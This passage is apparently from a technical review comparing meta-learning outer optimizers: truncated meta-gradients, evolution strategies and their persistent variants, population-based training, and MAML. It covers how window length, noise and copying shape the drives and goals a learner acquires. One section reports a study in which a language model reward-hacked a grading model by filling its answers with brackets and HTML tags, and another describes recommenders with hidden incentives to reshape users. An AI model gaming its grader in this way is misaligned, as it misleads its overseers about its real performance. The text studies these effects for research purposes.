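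$$A(K) = K, \qquad B(K) = 3\,\max(0,\,K-10)$$

After 5 steps, A leads B by 5 to 0. They are tied at 15 steps, and after 100 steps B leads by 270 to 100.

Backpropagation, evolution strategies and genetic algorithms all produce learners with drive B when the window is 100 steps and drive A when it is 5 steps. Let φ be the probability that a learner starts life with drive B. The average score is then 100 + 170φ over 100 steps and 5 − 5φ over 5 steps. Backpropagation finds a slope of 170 with the long window and −5 with the short one. An evolution strategy gets the same slopes on average, because both scores are linear in φ. A genetic algorithm copies the candidates with higher φ under the long window and lower φ under the short one.

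Sliding the window along the lifetime may not help, because the outer loop can keep whichever drive the agent began with, regardless of which is better over a lifetime. Suppose switching to B always starts a new 10-step delay, and the outer loop is scoring steps 51 to 55. In that window, an agent with drive A would lose 5 points by switching to B, and an agent that has had drive B from the start would lose 10 points by switching to A, so the outer loop leaves both as they are.

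A researcher who compared truncated backpropagation with a full-lifetime evolution strategy on this problem would find drive A with backpropagation and drive B with evolution. The difference would come entirely from the window length, but the researcher could easily attribute it to the optimizer.

### Why backpropagation stops early

Storing the learner's states can take a lot of memory. Ten thousand steps of a learner with ten million weights, at four bytes each, would take 400 gigabytes for the weights alone. Programs can store only some of the states and recompute the rest, so that memory grows with roughly the square root of the number of steps, but this adds computation.

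*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes a further saving, which cut memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25% without approximating the meta-gradient. Standard software computes a meta-gradient by running a backward pass through the learner's own backward passes, and stores intermediate results from both. Because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, a forward pass through the backward pass can compute the same quantity while storing less. This makes longer windows practical, but memory use and running time still grow in proportion to the window.

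More memory would not help when the inner learning is chaotic, because the gradient then explodes. Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, gives an example in which a point hops around the interval from −1 to 1 according to a fixed rule. In the long run it crosses from the left half to the right on a fraction *p* of its steps there, and from right to left on a fraction *q*. The reward is the point's position, which gives a long-run average of

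$$R = \frac{p-q}{2(p+q)}$$

At *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.3, the slope of *R* with respect to *p* is 1.2, but the gradient computed by backpropagation through the hops grows without bound. Each hop stretches small differences by a factor of at least 1.25, so an early difference grows at least five-billion-fold over 100 hops. Real differences can't grow that much because the point never leaves the interval, but a derivative describes only infinitesimal differences and has no such limit. Yom also estimated the slope by comparing complete runs with slightly different values of *p* and *q*, which converged slowly to the right answer.

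An evolution strategy works in this second way, and its blurring of the outer objective smooths out much of the chaotic detail. The drawback is time. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, compare the costs of one outer update:

| Method | Computation | Memory | Covers the whole lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
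| Full backpropagation | *T*(*F* + *B*) | *TS* | Yes |
| Truncated backpropagation | *K*(*F* + *B*) | *KS* | No |
| Full-lifetime ES | *NTF* | *NS* | Yes |
| Truncated ES | *NKF* | *NS* | No |

Here *T* is the length of the lifetime, *K* the length of the window, *N* the number of perturbed copies and *S* the size of the learner's state. *F* and *B* are the amounts of compute needed for one forward and one backward step. In a full-lifetime ES, all *N* copies must finish their lifetimes before the outer parameters change, so researchers often truncate the ES too when lifetimes run to thousands of steps.

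### What a short window favors

The best-documented effect of truncation is on learning rates. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found that outer loops with a 100-step window, typical at the time, set learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. They analyzed the effect using a bowl-shaped loss with noisy gradients.

Suppose, for example, that the loss is *x*²/2 + 0.01*y*²/2, the learner starts at *x* = 0 and *y* = 10, and its measurements of the slope along *x* have random noise with variance 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the noise keeps moving *x* away from its best value of 0, but *y* steadily improves. With a learning rate of 0.05, *x* stays closer to 0, but *y* hardly moves. After 10 steps the expected loss is 0.62 with the large rate and 0.50 with the small one, so a 10-step window favors the small rate. After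 500 steps the expected losses are 0.17 and 0.32, and the large rate is clearly better.

A low learning rate here corresponds to drive A. Exploration in reinforcement learning resembles drive B, since an agent that tries unfamiliar actions usually gets less reward now but may get more later. We should expect short windows to discourage both exploration and fast learning, and to favor proxies that bring reward quickly. Natural selection has less of this bias because it acts on lifetime reproduction. So if evolved animals have more patient drives than agents trained with truncated meta-gradients, that is weak evidence about how selection differs from gradients.

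### A learning rule that knows its deadline

The most direct swap of optimizers in this area is in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from Learned Policy Gradient, a neural network that replaces the usual formula for updating an agent. The network reads a stretch of the agent's experience in reverse order, including the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the agent's predictions. It then outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its policy and predictions toward them. The meaning of the predictions is not fixed in advance, so the outer loop can shape that too. The outer parameters are the network's weights.

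Jackson and colleagues added two inputs to the rule: the fraction of the agent's lifetime that has passed and the logarithm of the lifetime's total length. With this information, a rule could have agents explore for longer when they have more time. They trained the rule once with an ES and once with meta-gradients, both times on randomly generated grid worlds with lifetimes of varying length.

The ES scored each perturbed network by the agent's return at the end of its lifetime. Both networks in a mirrored pair ran on the same grid world, and the update depended only on which one did better, so worlds with large rewards couldn't dominate the update. The meta-gradient version backpropagated through a window of five agent updates, much less than a full lifetime.

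The ES-trained rule earned a higher final return than the meta-gradient version at every lifetime length. It also adapted to the length, keeping agents' behavior random for longer and making smaller updates on average when lifetimes were longer. Agents with long lifetimes typically did worse at any given step than agents with short ones, but later surpassed the short-lived agents' final scores. The meta-gradient version showed no such adaptation. Its learning curves for different lifetime lengths were indistinguishable, and the size of its updates changed over a lifetime on nearly the same schedule whatever the total length.

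The ES-trained rule with time inputs beat an ES-trained rule without them at every length, and on one sparse-reward task it reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps. Giving the older rule a hand-designed learning-rate schedule made no significant difference. Jackson and colleagues also added a time input to a more constrained rule, Learned Policy Optimization, and trained it with an ES on a simplified version of Space Invaders. Early in an agent's life, this rule tended to make the agent more likely to repeat whatever it had tried. By the end, it tended to make the agent less likely to do so, and the rule had become much more cautious. They didn't train this second rule with meta-gradients.

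Jackson and colleagues conclude that meta-gradient methods cannot learn temporal awareness, and suggest more tentatively that truncation is the cause. The truncation explanation seems much better supported than the general conclusion. Over the next five updates, an agent with a thousand updates left faces almost the same problem as one with a hundred thousand left. The outer loop can therefore hardly improve a five-update objective by using the lifetime's length, whether it estimates gradients by backpropagation or perturbation.

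The experiment can't settle this because it changed both the optimizer and the window. It didn't test ES with a five-update window or the meta-gradient with a much longer one. Unlike the meta-gradient, ES also smoothed its objective and used only which score in each pair was higher.

### Separating the optimizer from the window

Other experiments have held the window fixed and changed the optimizer. One uses a task called influence balancing, in which a single outer parameter θ has opposite effects in the short and long run. For example, in a chain of three units, each unit keeps half its value at every step and adds half the value of the unit behind it. The first unit also receives +θ at each step, and the other two receive −θ. The first unit's value is θ after one and two steps, but it falls to θ/2 after three, turns negative after four and settles at −2θ. Someone who watched only the first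 three steps would conclude that raising θ raises the first unit's value.

On a longer version of this chain, Vicol and colleagues found in 2021 that truncated backpropagation failed with windows of 1 and 10 steps. A follow-up, *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023), also tested a truncated ES, which behaved exactly like backpropagation with a one-step window. The two papers differ on whether 100 steps are enough for backpropagation to move in the right direction. We would expect the two optimizers to agree on average because the system is linear and its loss is quadratic, but the result shows that an ES has no built-in protection against a short horizon.

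The 2021 paper's main contribution is a way to use short windows without the bias. An ordinary truncated ES perturbs the outer parameters, scores one window, and then returns all its copies to a common state. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) instead let each copy of the learner live on with its own history. Each copy gets a new perturbation in every window, and the method keeps a running total, ξ, of all the perturbations that the copy has had so far. After each window the estimated slope is

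$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i\, L_i$$

where *L* is the copy's loss in the latest window. That loss depends on everything that happened to the copy earlier, so PES multiplies it by the whole history of perturbations and not just the most recent one. In the example with two drives, a copy nudged toward B in its first window earns nothing there. When it begins to earn 3 points per step a few windows later, its running total still contains the early nudge, which now gets the credit.

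On a simulated swimming robot, PES with short windows matched an ES that scored complete episodes, and it needed slightly fewer steps. Truncated ES failed. Vicol and colleagues also used PES and truncated ES to train a learned optimizer, a neural network that replaces the standard formula for updating weights. With lifetimes of 1,000 steps and windows of 4, PES reached lower losses and varied less between runs.

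Another experiment by Vicol and colleagues comes close to a full two-by-two comparison. The outer parameters were the initial and final learning rates for a small regression problem, and the outer objective had one best solution and many local optima. Every method started from the same point. To compute a gradient over the whole lifetime, they carried the derivative forward along with the learner's state. This avoids a window but requires far too much computation when there are many outer parameters.

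| | Short window | Whole lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | Got stuck in a poor region | Got stuck in a poor region |
| Evolution strategy | Made more progress, but biased | Found a substantially better solution |

Both window length and blurring mattered in this case. The gradient method still did poorly with a longer window because it got stuck in fine ripples in the objective, and the ES still did poorly with a short window even though it blurred those ripples. The choice of optimizer can therefore still affect the result when the windows match, at least when the objective is rugged. However, this was a toy problem with two outer parameters, and it measured scores rather than goals.

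PES becomes noisier as the number of windows grows, because each copy's running total includes more random perturbations. In a test on ordinary text, the variance fell slightly at first and then rose in proportion to the number of windows. ES-Single, the method in the 2023 paper, draws one perturbation for each copy and keeps it for the copy's whole lifetime. Its estimate is mathematically the same as a full-lifetime ES estimate, but it can update the outer parameters after every window. Its variance doesn't depend on the number of windows, although it still grows with the number of outer parameters.

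On influence balancing, ES-Single worked with as few as 4 copies, while PES needed 1,000 to perform well. Vicol and colleagues also trained a learned optimizer over lifetimes of 5,000 steps with windows of 10 steps. Truncated ES failed because of its bias, and PES did poorly because of its noise. ES-Single did much better than either.

They describe a family of such estimators that differ in how often they draw new perturbations and how often they update the outer parameters. Doing both once per lifetime gives full-lifetime ES. Doing both once per window gives PES, and drawing perturbations once per lifetime but updating every window gives ES-Single.

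All the methods that update the outer parameters mid-lifetime suffer from hysteresis. After an update, the learner's current state still reflects the earlier parameters, so the score depends on both old and new values. Small outer steps reduce the problem. Updating only at the end of each lifetime removes it but makes training much slower.

These estimators allow a better-controlled version of Jackson and colleagues' experiment. An ES with a five-update window would show how much of the failure to adapt came from truncation, and ES-Single with the same window would show whether restoring the long-run effects fixes it. The results above suggest that the truncated ES would also fail to adapt to the length of the lifetime.

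### What meta-gradients can still do

Later work has not run this comparison. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of discovering learning rules, including having a language model propose them as code. It cites Jackson and colleagues' finding that evolution often discovers better rules than meta-gradients do, but for diversity it uses meta-gradients for Learned Policy Gradient and an ES for all the other rules. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of the rule.

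The main findings were that language models found effective rules from few trials if they started from a good algorithm, and that training a second network to imitate a learned rule sometimes improved performance without further experience in the environment.

The strongest evidence that meta-gradients can produce good learning rules is DiscoRL, a rule that Google DeepMind discovered this way and published in *Nature* (Oh et al., 2025). Many agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment, and used one shared network to compute their updates. Their performance fed into a meta-gradient that adjusted this network. The agents were a population only in a loose sense, since they didn't compete to be copied. To make the computation practical, the team used Kemaev and colleagues' memory-saving method along with several others.

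A version of DiscoRL discovered on 57 Atari games also worked on two sets of environments that weren't used to discover it. A second version, discovered on all of these environments, was then applied to three more unfamiliar domains, including the dungeon game NetHack. The discovered rules beat or rivaled the best existing algorithms on several challenging benchmarks, and they improved as the number and variety of environments used for discovery increased.

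This is hard to reconcile with Yom's conclusion that gradient descent is unfit to produce learning systems. Yom's example shows that a gradient can be useless over a long chaotic run, but an outer loop may not need to differentiate through the whole run to find a good rule. This may be partly because agents can learn to predict events beyond the window. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL's predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's future behavior would be. If an agent with drive B can predict its later income, that prediction can serve as an immediate reward for preparation. But DiscoRL had no evolutionary counterpart, so we can't tell from its success which optimizer would have found the better rule, or whether the two rules would have led agents to pursue different things.

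Another approach extends the meta-gradient's horizon. In AIhub's interview *Bootstrapped meta learning* (2022), Sebastian Flennerhag said that no existing algorithm dealt with this kind of myopia at scale, and that the best available option was to use longer windows despite the extra computation. His team's alternative runs the learner for some steps past the window and uses the result as a target for it to reach sooner, while backpropagating only through the original window. But the target still comes from the current learning rule, so it may provide little information about a strategy that the rule never leads the agent to try.

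Yom's own proposal keeps selection but tries to reduce the computation it requires. The learner's own state would determine which mutations it produces, and selection would favor learners that perform well over long periods. Yom estimates that, when scores are noisy, the number of trials needed to estimate a gradient grows with the square of the number of parameters, which would make gradient estimation impractical for billion-parameter models. This estimate looks too pessimistic for pretrained models, since Dailey and colleagues improved one with seven billion parameters using thirty perturbations per step.

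When selection copies a learner in its current state, a longer evaluation is not always better, because the score can lag behind the quality it is meant to measure. In a small simulation by Yom, the best run's underlying ability peaked at a time of about 0.25, but the runs' performances were easiest to tell apart at about 1. By then the winner had lost some of that ability. Yom therefore suggests judging a learner late and copying it as it was earlier. Most meta-learning avoids this problem by copying outer parameters that stay fixed throughout a lifetime.

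### When several solutions score equally

Truncation can also influence the result when every candidate solution earns the same full-lifetime score. Suppose a learner has two drives, with strengths *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the outer loop sets a target for each, *u*₁ and *u*₂. At each inner step, *w*₁ moves half the remaining distance to its target, and *w*₂ moves a twentieth. The outer objective is highest when the two strengths add up to 2 after learning, so any pair of targets that adds up to 2 achieves the highest score.

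When both targets start at zero, the exact meta-gradient raises them equally until they reach (1, 1). If backpropagation covers only the last inner step, it measures ten times as much influence from the fast drive as from the slow one, and the targets stop at about (1.82, 0.18). With a ten-step window, they stop at about (1.43, 0.57). All three learners score perfectly, but the shorter the window, the more the learner relies on its fast drive. An ES limited to the same window would estimate the same slopes on average, so it would also favor the fast drive.

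Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. In one experiment, the outer loop placed 13 artificial data points so that a curve fitted to them would pass through a single real point. Infinitely many arrangements do this, and cruder approximations of the gradient led to different ones with larger values. They also proved that when both losses are quadratic and the inner learner starts from zero each time, the exact gradient leads to the optimal solution closest to the initial outer parameters. A truncated gradient can lead to a different solution that is equally good by the outer objective.

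The result also depends on whether the learner restarts between outer updates. A cold start retrains it from scratch after every update, while a warm start continues training from where it left off. Vicol and colleagues used an outer loop to design one artificial image, with a label that could mix several digits, so that a classifier trained only on that image would recognize real handwritten digits. With cold starts, the classifier reached 30.7% accuracy. With warm starts, it reached 90.8%, but a new classifier trained on the final image reached only 12.9%, barely better than guessing.

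The warm-started classifier had learned from the whole sequence of images that the outer loop produced, and the final image contained very little of that information. Similarly, a learner carried over from one outer update to the next may have goals that the final outer parameters would not produce in a fresh learner. Full-lifetime evolution strategies normally start every learner fresh, while truncated methods carry learners over from window to window, so swapping optimizers can also change whether learners are carried over.

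All the methods in the 2022 study used gradients, but differences in window length and in how the learner restarts were enough to lead to different solutions.

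## What perturbation and populations select for besides the score

Even if every outer optimizer scores the same full lifetime and starts every learner fresh, an evolution strategy differs from backpropagation because it scores the average result of noisy copies of the outer parameters. If the noise scale σ is large, this average can rank two solutions differently than their own scores do.

### Broad peaks and narrow peaks

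Imagine an outer objective with two bell-shaped peaks along one outer parameter φ. One peak, at φ = 0, has a height of 1 and a width (standard deviation) of 0.1. The other, at φ = 3, has a height of 0.8 and a width of 1. Averaging over Gaussian noise flattens a peak of height *h* and width *w* to

$$h_\sigma = \frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 0.5, blurring lowers the narrow peak to 0.20 and the broad one to 0.72. The broad peak's tail adds 0.02 at φ = 0, which brings the narrow peak to about 0.22, still below the broad one. The ranking reverses at a σ of about 0.08.

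An ES doesn't always reach the peak with the higher average. With σ = 0.5, a small bump remains near φ = 0, and an ES that starts there with small steps tends to stay. With σ = 1, the bump is gone and the ES moves to the broad peak.

The effect grows with the number of parameters. In 100 dimensions with σ = 0.1, a peak of width 1 in every direction keeps 61% of its height, while a peak half as wide keeps 14%.

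A genetic algorithm that keeps its best candidate unchanged will stay on the narrow peak once it finds it. If every parent is replaced, the children's scores matter more. With mutations of scale 0.5, the children of a parent on the narrow peak average 0.22 and those of a parent on the broad peak average 0.72, so selection can favor the broad peak here too. Grimmer points out more generally that a population's spread blurs the fitness landscape it searches. But that spread can shrink when precision improves the score, whereas the usual ES has a fixed σ and can't reduce the noise on weights that need exact values.

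The broad peak could belong to a crude proxy. In the maze where every door is red, suppose an agent can seek red things with one weight that works at almost any positive value, but needs several weights in the right proportions to recognize a door. A red-seeker and a door-seeker score the same without noise, but noise in the weights breaks the door-seeker more often, so an ES would favor the red-seeker.

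In other cases the broad peak belongs to the intended goal, because scoring well on the proxy depends on a quirk that only precise behavior can exploit. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in unintended ways, often corresponds to sharp peaks. They trained language models with ordinary gradients plus a penalty on the gradient's length, which steers training toward flat regions. In one experiment, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math, using a second language model to grade its answers. It solved 37.5% of the test problems before training and 1.9% after training without a penalty. With the usual remedy, which keeps a model close to its starting point, it reached 55.5%, and with the gradient penalty,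 67.8%. In a similar run with a smaller model, training without a penalty produced answers full of extra brackets and HTML tags that fooled the grading model.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method might favor peaks that are flat but wrong, although they didn't observe this. The red-seeker would be an example. Flatness therefore helps only if the unwanted goal needs more precision than the wanted one, and we usually don't know in advance whether it does.

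A difference in width may also have nothing to do with goals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, analyze an update that uses one mirrored pair of perturbations, as an ES can. For small σ, it minimizes approximately

$$L_\sigma(x) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

where tr *H* is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the parameters. The extra term vanishes as σ goes to zero, the limit in which ES and gradient descent agree.

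A two-weight version of their example shows how this term affects which of several tied solutions is reached. Let the loss be (*yz* − 1)²/2, which is zero whenever the weights *y* and *z* multiply to 1. The curvatures add up to 2 at (1, 1) and to about 100 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent with tiny steps preserves the difference between *y*² and *z*², so its solution depends on where it started. The perturbation method drives that difference to zero on average, which leads toward (1, 1). If the network multiplies its input by both weights, it behaves identically at the two solutions, so the choice of optimizer here affects the weights but not any goal.

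Gradient methods can also favor broad peaks. Zhang and colleagues point out that computing the gradient at a randomly perturbed point and applying it to the current one also minimizes the blurred loss on average. The preference therefore comes from adding noise to the parameters and doesn't require selection.

### How robust the solutions are in practice

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) first demonstrated the effect on artificial landscapes with two parameters. One was a hill with a small hole of zero fitness in place of its summit. With σ = 0.002, the ES settled on the rim of the hole, as gradient ascent did. With σ = 0.16, it settled in the middle of the hole, because most of its perturbed copies landed on the surrounding high ground, even though the central parameters themselves scored zero.

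On another landscape, a flat gap of zero fitness separated the starting area from higher ground. An ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap, but stayed where it was when there was nothing worth reaching on the other side. Gradient ascent couldn't cross without momentum, and with momentum it entered the gap whether or not there was higher ground beyond it.

Lehman and colleagues then compared an ES, a GA and TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a policy-gradient method) on teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. All three methods trained networks of the same design, with about 167,000 weights. From each method, they took ten independently trained networks that scored about 6,000 points. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each network, ran every copy 100 times, and divided the median copy's score by the original network's score.

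With noise of σ = 0.02, the ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the GA or TRPO networks (p < 0.01). The GA networks were the least robust, even when the noise was only σ = 0.00224, the scale of their own mutations. The TRPO networks were significantly more robust than the GA networks at both noise levels (p < 0.01), although TRPO never perturbs weights during training.

The two evolutionary methods came first and last, so a simple contrast between evolution and gradients doesn't explain this ordering. The size of the noise in training is a more likely explanation for the ES's lead. The ES had trained with σ = 0.02, exactly the noise in the main test, while the GA had trained with mutations about nine times smaller, because larger ones destabilized it. These networks also didn't learn within a lifetime, and the test measured how well they walked, which is weak evidence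 of what they would pursue in a new situation.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the ES estimate of the slope approaches a finite-difference estimate as the number of perturbations grows. A finite-difference method compares the scores at perturbed points with the score at the current one. Its estimate differs from the ES estimate only by the current score times the average perturbation, which tends to zero. This result is consistent with that of Lehman and colleagues, because a finite difference over large steps also measures the slope of the blurred landscape.

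Later experiments have made the robustness finding look less general. Zhang and colleagues found that their perturbation method reached flatter solutions than gradient descent on simple classifiers. But when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, both methods reduced the curvature, and gradient descent usually ended with less. They suggest that large learning rates may be the reason, since these are also known to steer gradient descent away from sharp regions.

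In the Sudoku experiment by Dailey and colleagues, training with an ES made a model less tolerant of the ES's noise. At the start, perturbations of σ = 0.001 hardly changed the average score. After 500 steps, perturbed models scored several standard deviations below their parent, even though the weights could still drift a long way in irrelevant directions without harm. An ES optimizes the average score of its perturbed copies, and that average can rise even as the copies fall further behind the parent.

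Dailey and colleagues also tried values of σ four to ten times smaller. Some copies then beat the parent, but the model improved much less because noise in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions. Engineers therefore have reasons other than robustness to choose a large σ. Lehman and colleagues likewise took their σ from earlier work that had chosen it for performance.

Lehman and colleagues left open whether networks that tolerate noise in their weights also tolerate changes in their surroundings. There is some evidence that they do. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Lee and Yoon that agents on flatter reward peaks cope better with uncertainty in their actions, observations and rewards. But this result is about performance, and an agent could perform robustly while pursuing a proxy.

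### When the noise comes before the learning

In meta-learning, the noise perturbs the outer parameters, and the inner learner can undo some of it as it trains. In the one-weight example, where each inner step halves the distance to the target, a perturbation of 0.5 in the starting weight shrinks to 0.25 after one step and to about 0.016 after five. A peak that is narrow in the final weights can therefore be broad in the starting weights. An ES that tunes starting weights will tend to favor those from which the learner can correct errors.

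An agent learns from a perturbed reward function for its whole life and cannot correct it. On the grid with food and water, an ES with a large σ would tend to keep the rewards well away from values that make agents neglect eating, even if the best-scoring rewards were close to those values. In that case, the learned drives would be weaker or stronger than those an exact meta-gradient would find.

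### Lineages that adapt

A population can also select for how well descendants will do, which a current score doesn't measure. A gene that raises an organism's fitness but kills half of the offspring that inherit it can lose to a less fit rival. Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, argue that large populations in changing environments therefore evolve to adapt faster, even when no outer loop scores adaptation.

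Their simplest test uses genomes made of two numbers, *X* and *R*. Fitness is just *X*. *R* determines how far a child's *X* can differ from its parent's:

$$X' = X + 1.05^{R}\,\epsilon_1, \qquad R' = R + \epsilon_2$$

where ε₁ and ε₂ are standard Gaussian noise. A larger *R* does nothing for a genome's own fitness but produces more extreme children, and selection can exploit the best of them. In a population with 1,000 new children per generation, where weaker genomes declined gradually, *R* rose steadily and fitness improved at an accelerating rate. In a greedy version, only the fittest genome survived each generation and produced all 1,000 children. It led at first, but the population overtook it, and its *R* showed no clear trend.

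The greedy version fails because all the children in a generation have the same parent. They inherit the same mutation size for *X*, so having the highest *X* is no evidence that a child's new *R* is better. In a population, parents with different values of *R* compete. Those with a high *R* produce more of the very best children, which inherit the high *R*.

Frans and Witkowski say that evolution strategies fail to select for long-term benefit for the same reason. They tested only the greedy version, which copies the best child, not one that averages over its perturbations. Their conclusion should still hold for an averaging ES that scores *X* immediately, because perturbing *R* doesn't affect that score, so the estimated slope for *R* averages zero.

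An ES would favor a higher *R* if it scored each perturbed genome by its best child, because the best of 1,000 children exceeds its parent by about 3.2 × 1.05*ᴿ* on average. Selection in a lasting population produces this pressure automatically, but other optimizers can produce it if their score includes descendants.

The traits that evolve also depend on how the environment changes. In a second test, a genome had a position on a map and 16 numbers that set the chances of placing a child at various distances. Fitness was zero except inside scattered squares, whose values were reshuffled every ten generations. The evolved genomes usually placed a child at their own position, but placed some children 9 to 10 units away, the distance to the neighboring squares. When Frans and Witkowski did not reshuffle the values, the population evolved to mutate as little as possible. On a harder map with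 few good squares, the genomes evolved with reshuffling did far better than those evolved without it, which remained stuck near the center.

Robustness evolved on the static landscape without an ES. Once a population has found a good solution, most mutations are harmful, so the lineages that mutate least do best. This resembles the preference for broad peaks, except that here selection reduces the mutation itself.

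A third test evolved neural networks to move a two-jointed robot arm to a target that changed every 50 generations. The table shows their fitness after 50 generations on a new target. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Earlier evolution | Best genome | Average genome |
|---|---|---|
| Population, changing targets | −2.96 | −2.97 |
| Greedy, changing targets | −10.84 | −34.59 |
| Population, fixed target | −5.20 | −5.20 |
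| Random drift | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| None | −2.24 | −9.98 |

The population with changing targets became reliable but lost some flexibility. It had by far the best average, but its best genome did worse than the best one that started from scratch. Frans and Witkowski think the population had probably stopped mutating a slightly suboptimal part of the network.

In all three tests, populations adapt through mutation and selection, and no individual learns during its life. The results show which lineages survive, but we can only guess which inner goals selection would favor in individuals that do learn. Changing environments might favor learners whose goals a few mutations can redirect, while stable environments might favor learners whose goals mutations rarely disturb.

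### Incentives that copying brings out

An outer loop can also make a learner pursue something its own training gives it no reason to pursue. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners whose behavior changes the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its users better or by making them more predictable. If it learns only from its latest prediction, it normally has no tendency to make users more predictable, and Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so hidden.

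Their outer loop was population-based training (PBT), which runs many learners in parallel. Every *T* inner steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes the learning rates. It copies the learners' current weights as well as their settings, so it can select behavior directly during training.

In one of their two basic tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

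| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The inner learner ignores all future reward, so it should defect, and Krueger and colleagues count defecting as passing the test.

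The other test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both averaging zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes the randomness from the other on the next step. A learner fails if it accepts a larger error now to make its future task easier.

Without an outer loop, ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. With PBT and large populations, they often failed, even though the inner learning rule and performance measure were the same. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which give PBT more chances to copy, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner.

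Two control experiments help separate the effect of selection from the effect of scoring over a longer span. Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, and had it maximize the total reward over the last *T* steps. Agents then cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1. This part of the effect comes from the longer span, and we should expect it from any outer optimizer that can improve behavior over that span.

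PBT, however, produced cooperation even when *T* was 1 and it scored only a single step. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so it tends to receive the higher rewards that follow cooperation. If one agent in a cooperating population starts to defect, it has the highest score, 0.5, for one step, and PBT may copy it. On the next step it earns −0.5, less than any cooperator, and PBT may overwrite it. Selection can thus reward past behavior that affects the current reward, even if the score covers only the present step.

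An agent can learn to cooperate without selection too. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future reward, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action, and cooperative actions had mostly followed other cooperative actions. Without a specially chosen starting point, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that the one-step effect comes from crediting a current action with rewards that earlier actions earned. PBT does this by comparing learners with different histories.

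By the same reasoning, an ES with a one-step window should hide the incentive if it resets all its copies to a common state after each window. It should reveal the incentive if each copy keeps its own history, as in the persistent methods of Vicol and colleagues. Whether the copies restart or continue could therefore matter more than whether the outer loop uses ES or PBT.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, keeps several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of whichever competitor arrives next instead of its own. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with *T* = 1, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped every Q-learning run from settling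 on cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender was a small network trained to predict the next click. Every 10 steps, PBT selected among 20 such networks by accuracy. Over 20 trials, accuracy improved faster with PBT, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

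Some of this could be because better recommenders have more influence. To check, Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, PBT still caused more change than training without it, but at low accuracy it caused less. They compared PBT only with training that had no outer loop, so we can't tell whether a gradient-based outer loop would have changed the users as much. The result also depended on the mix of users changing faster than the users' interests did.

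Context swapping didn't work on the news service. It had no significant effect on how much PBT changed the users, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Each recommender had already shaped its own audience, so when it moved to another copy of the service, it found users with different interests, and its recommendations no longer suited them.

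## Learned starting weights compared on the same tasks

Researchers have used all three kinds of outer optimizer to choose a learner's starting weights, scoring the learner after a few training steps on a task.

### Backpropagating to the starting weights

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, which tunes the starting weights with meta-gradients. At each outer step, MAML draws several tasks. For each task *i*, it copies the current starting weights θ and takes one or more gradient steps on a small set of *K* examples:

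$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

It then measures the loss of the adapted weights on new examples from the same task and uses the meta-gradient to change θ so that this loss falls. It discards the adapted weights and begins the next outer step from the new θ.

In their simplest test, each task is a sine wave with its own height (between 0.1 and 5) and phase. A small network sees a few points on the wave and has to predict the rest. Finn and colleagues trained it with one inner step on ten points. On new waves, with only five points to learn from, the mean squared errors were:

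| Starting weights | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Pretrained on all the waves | 2.41 | 2.19 |
| Average of 500 separately trained networks (best version) | 2.91 | 2.71 |

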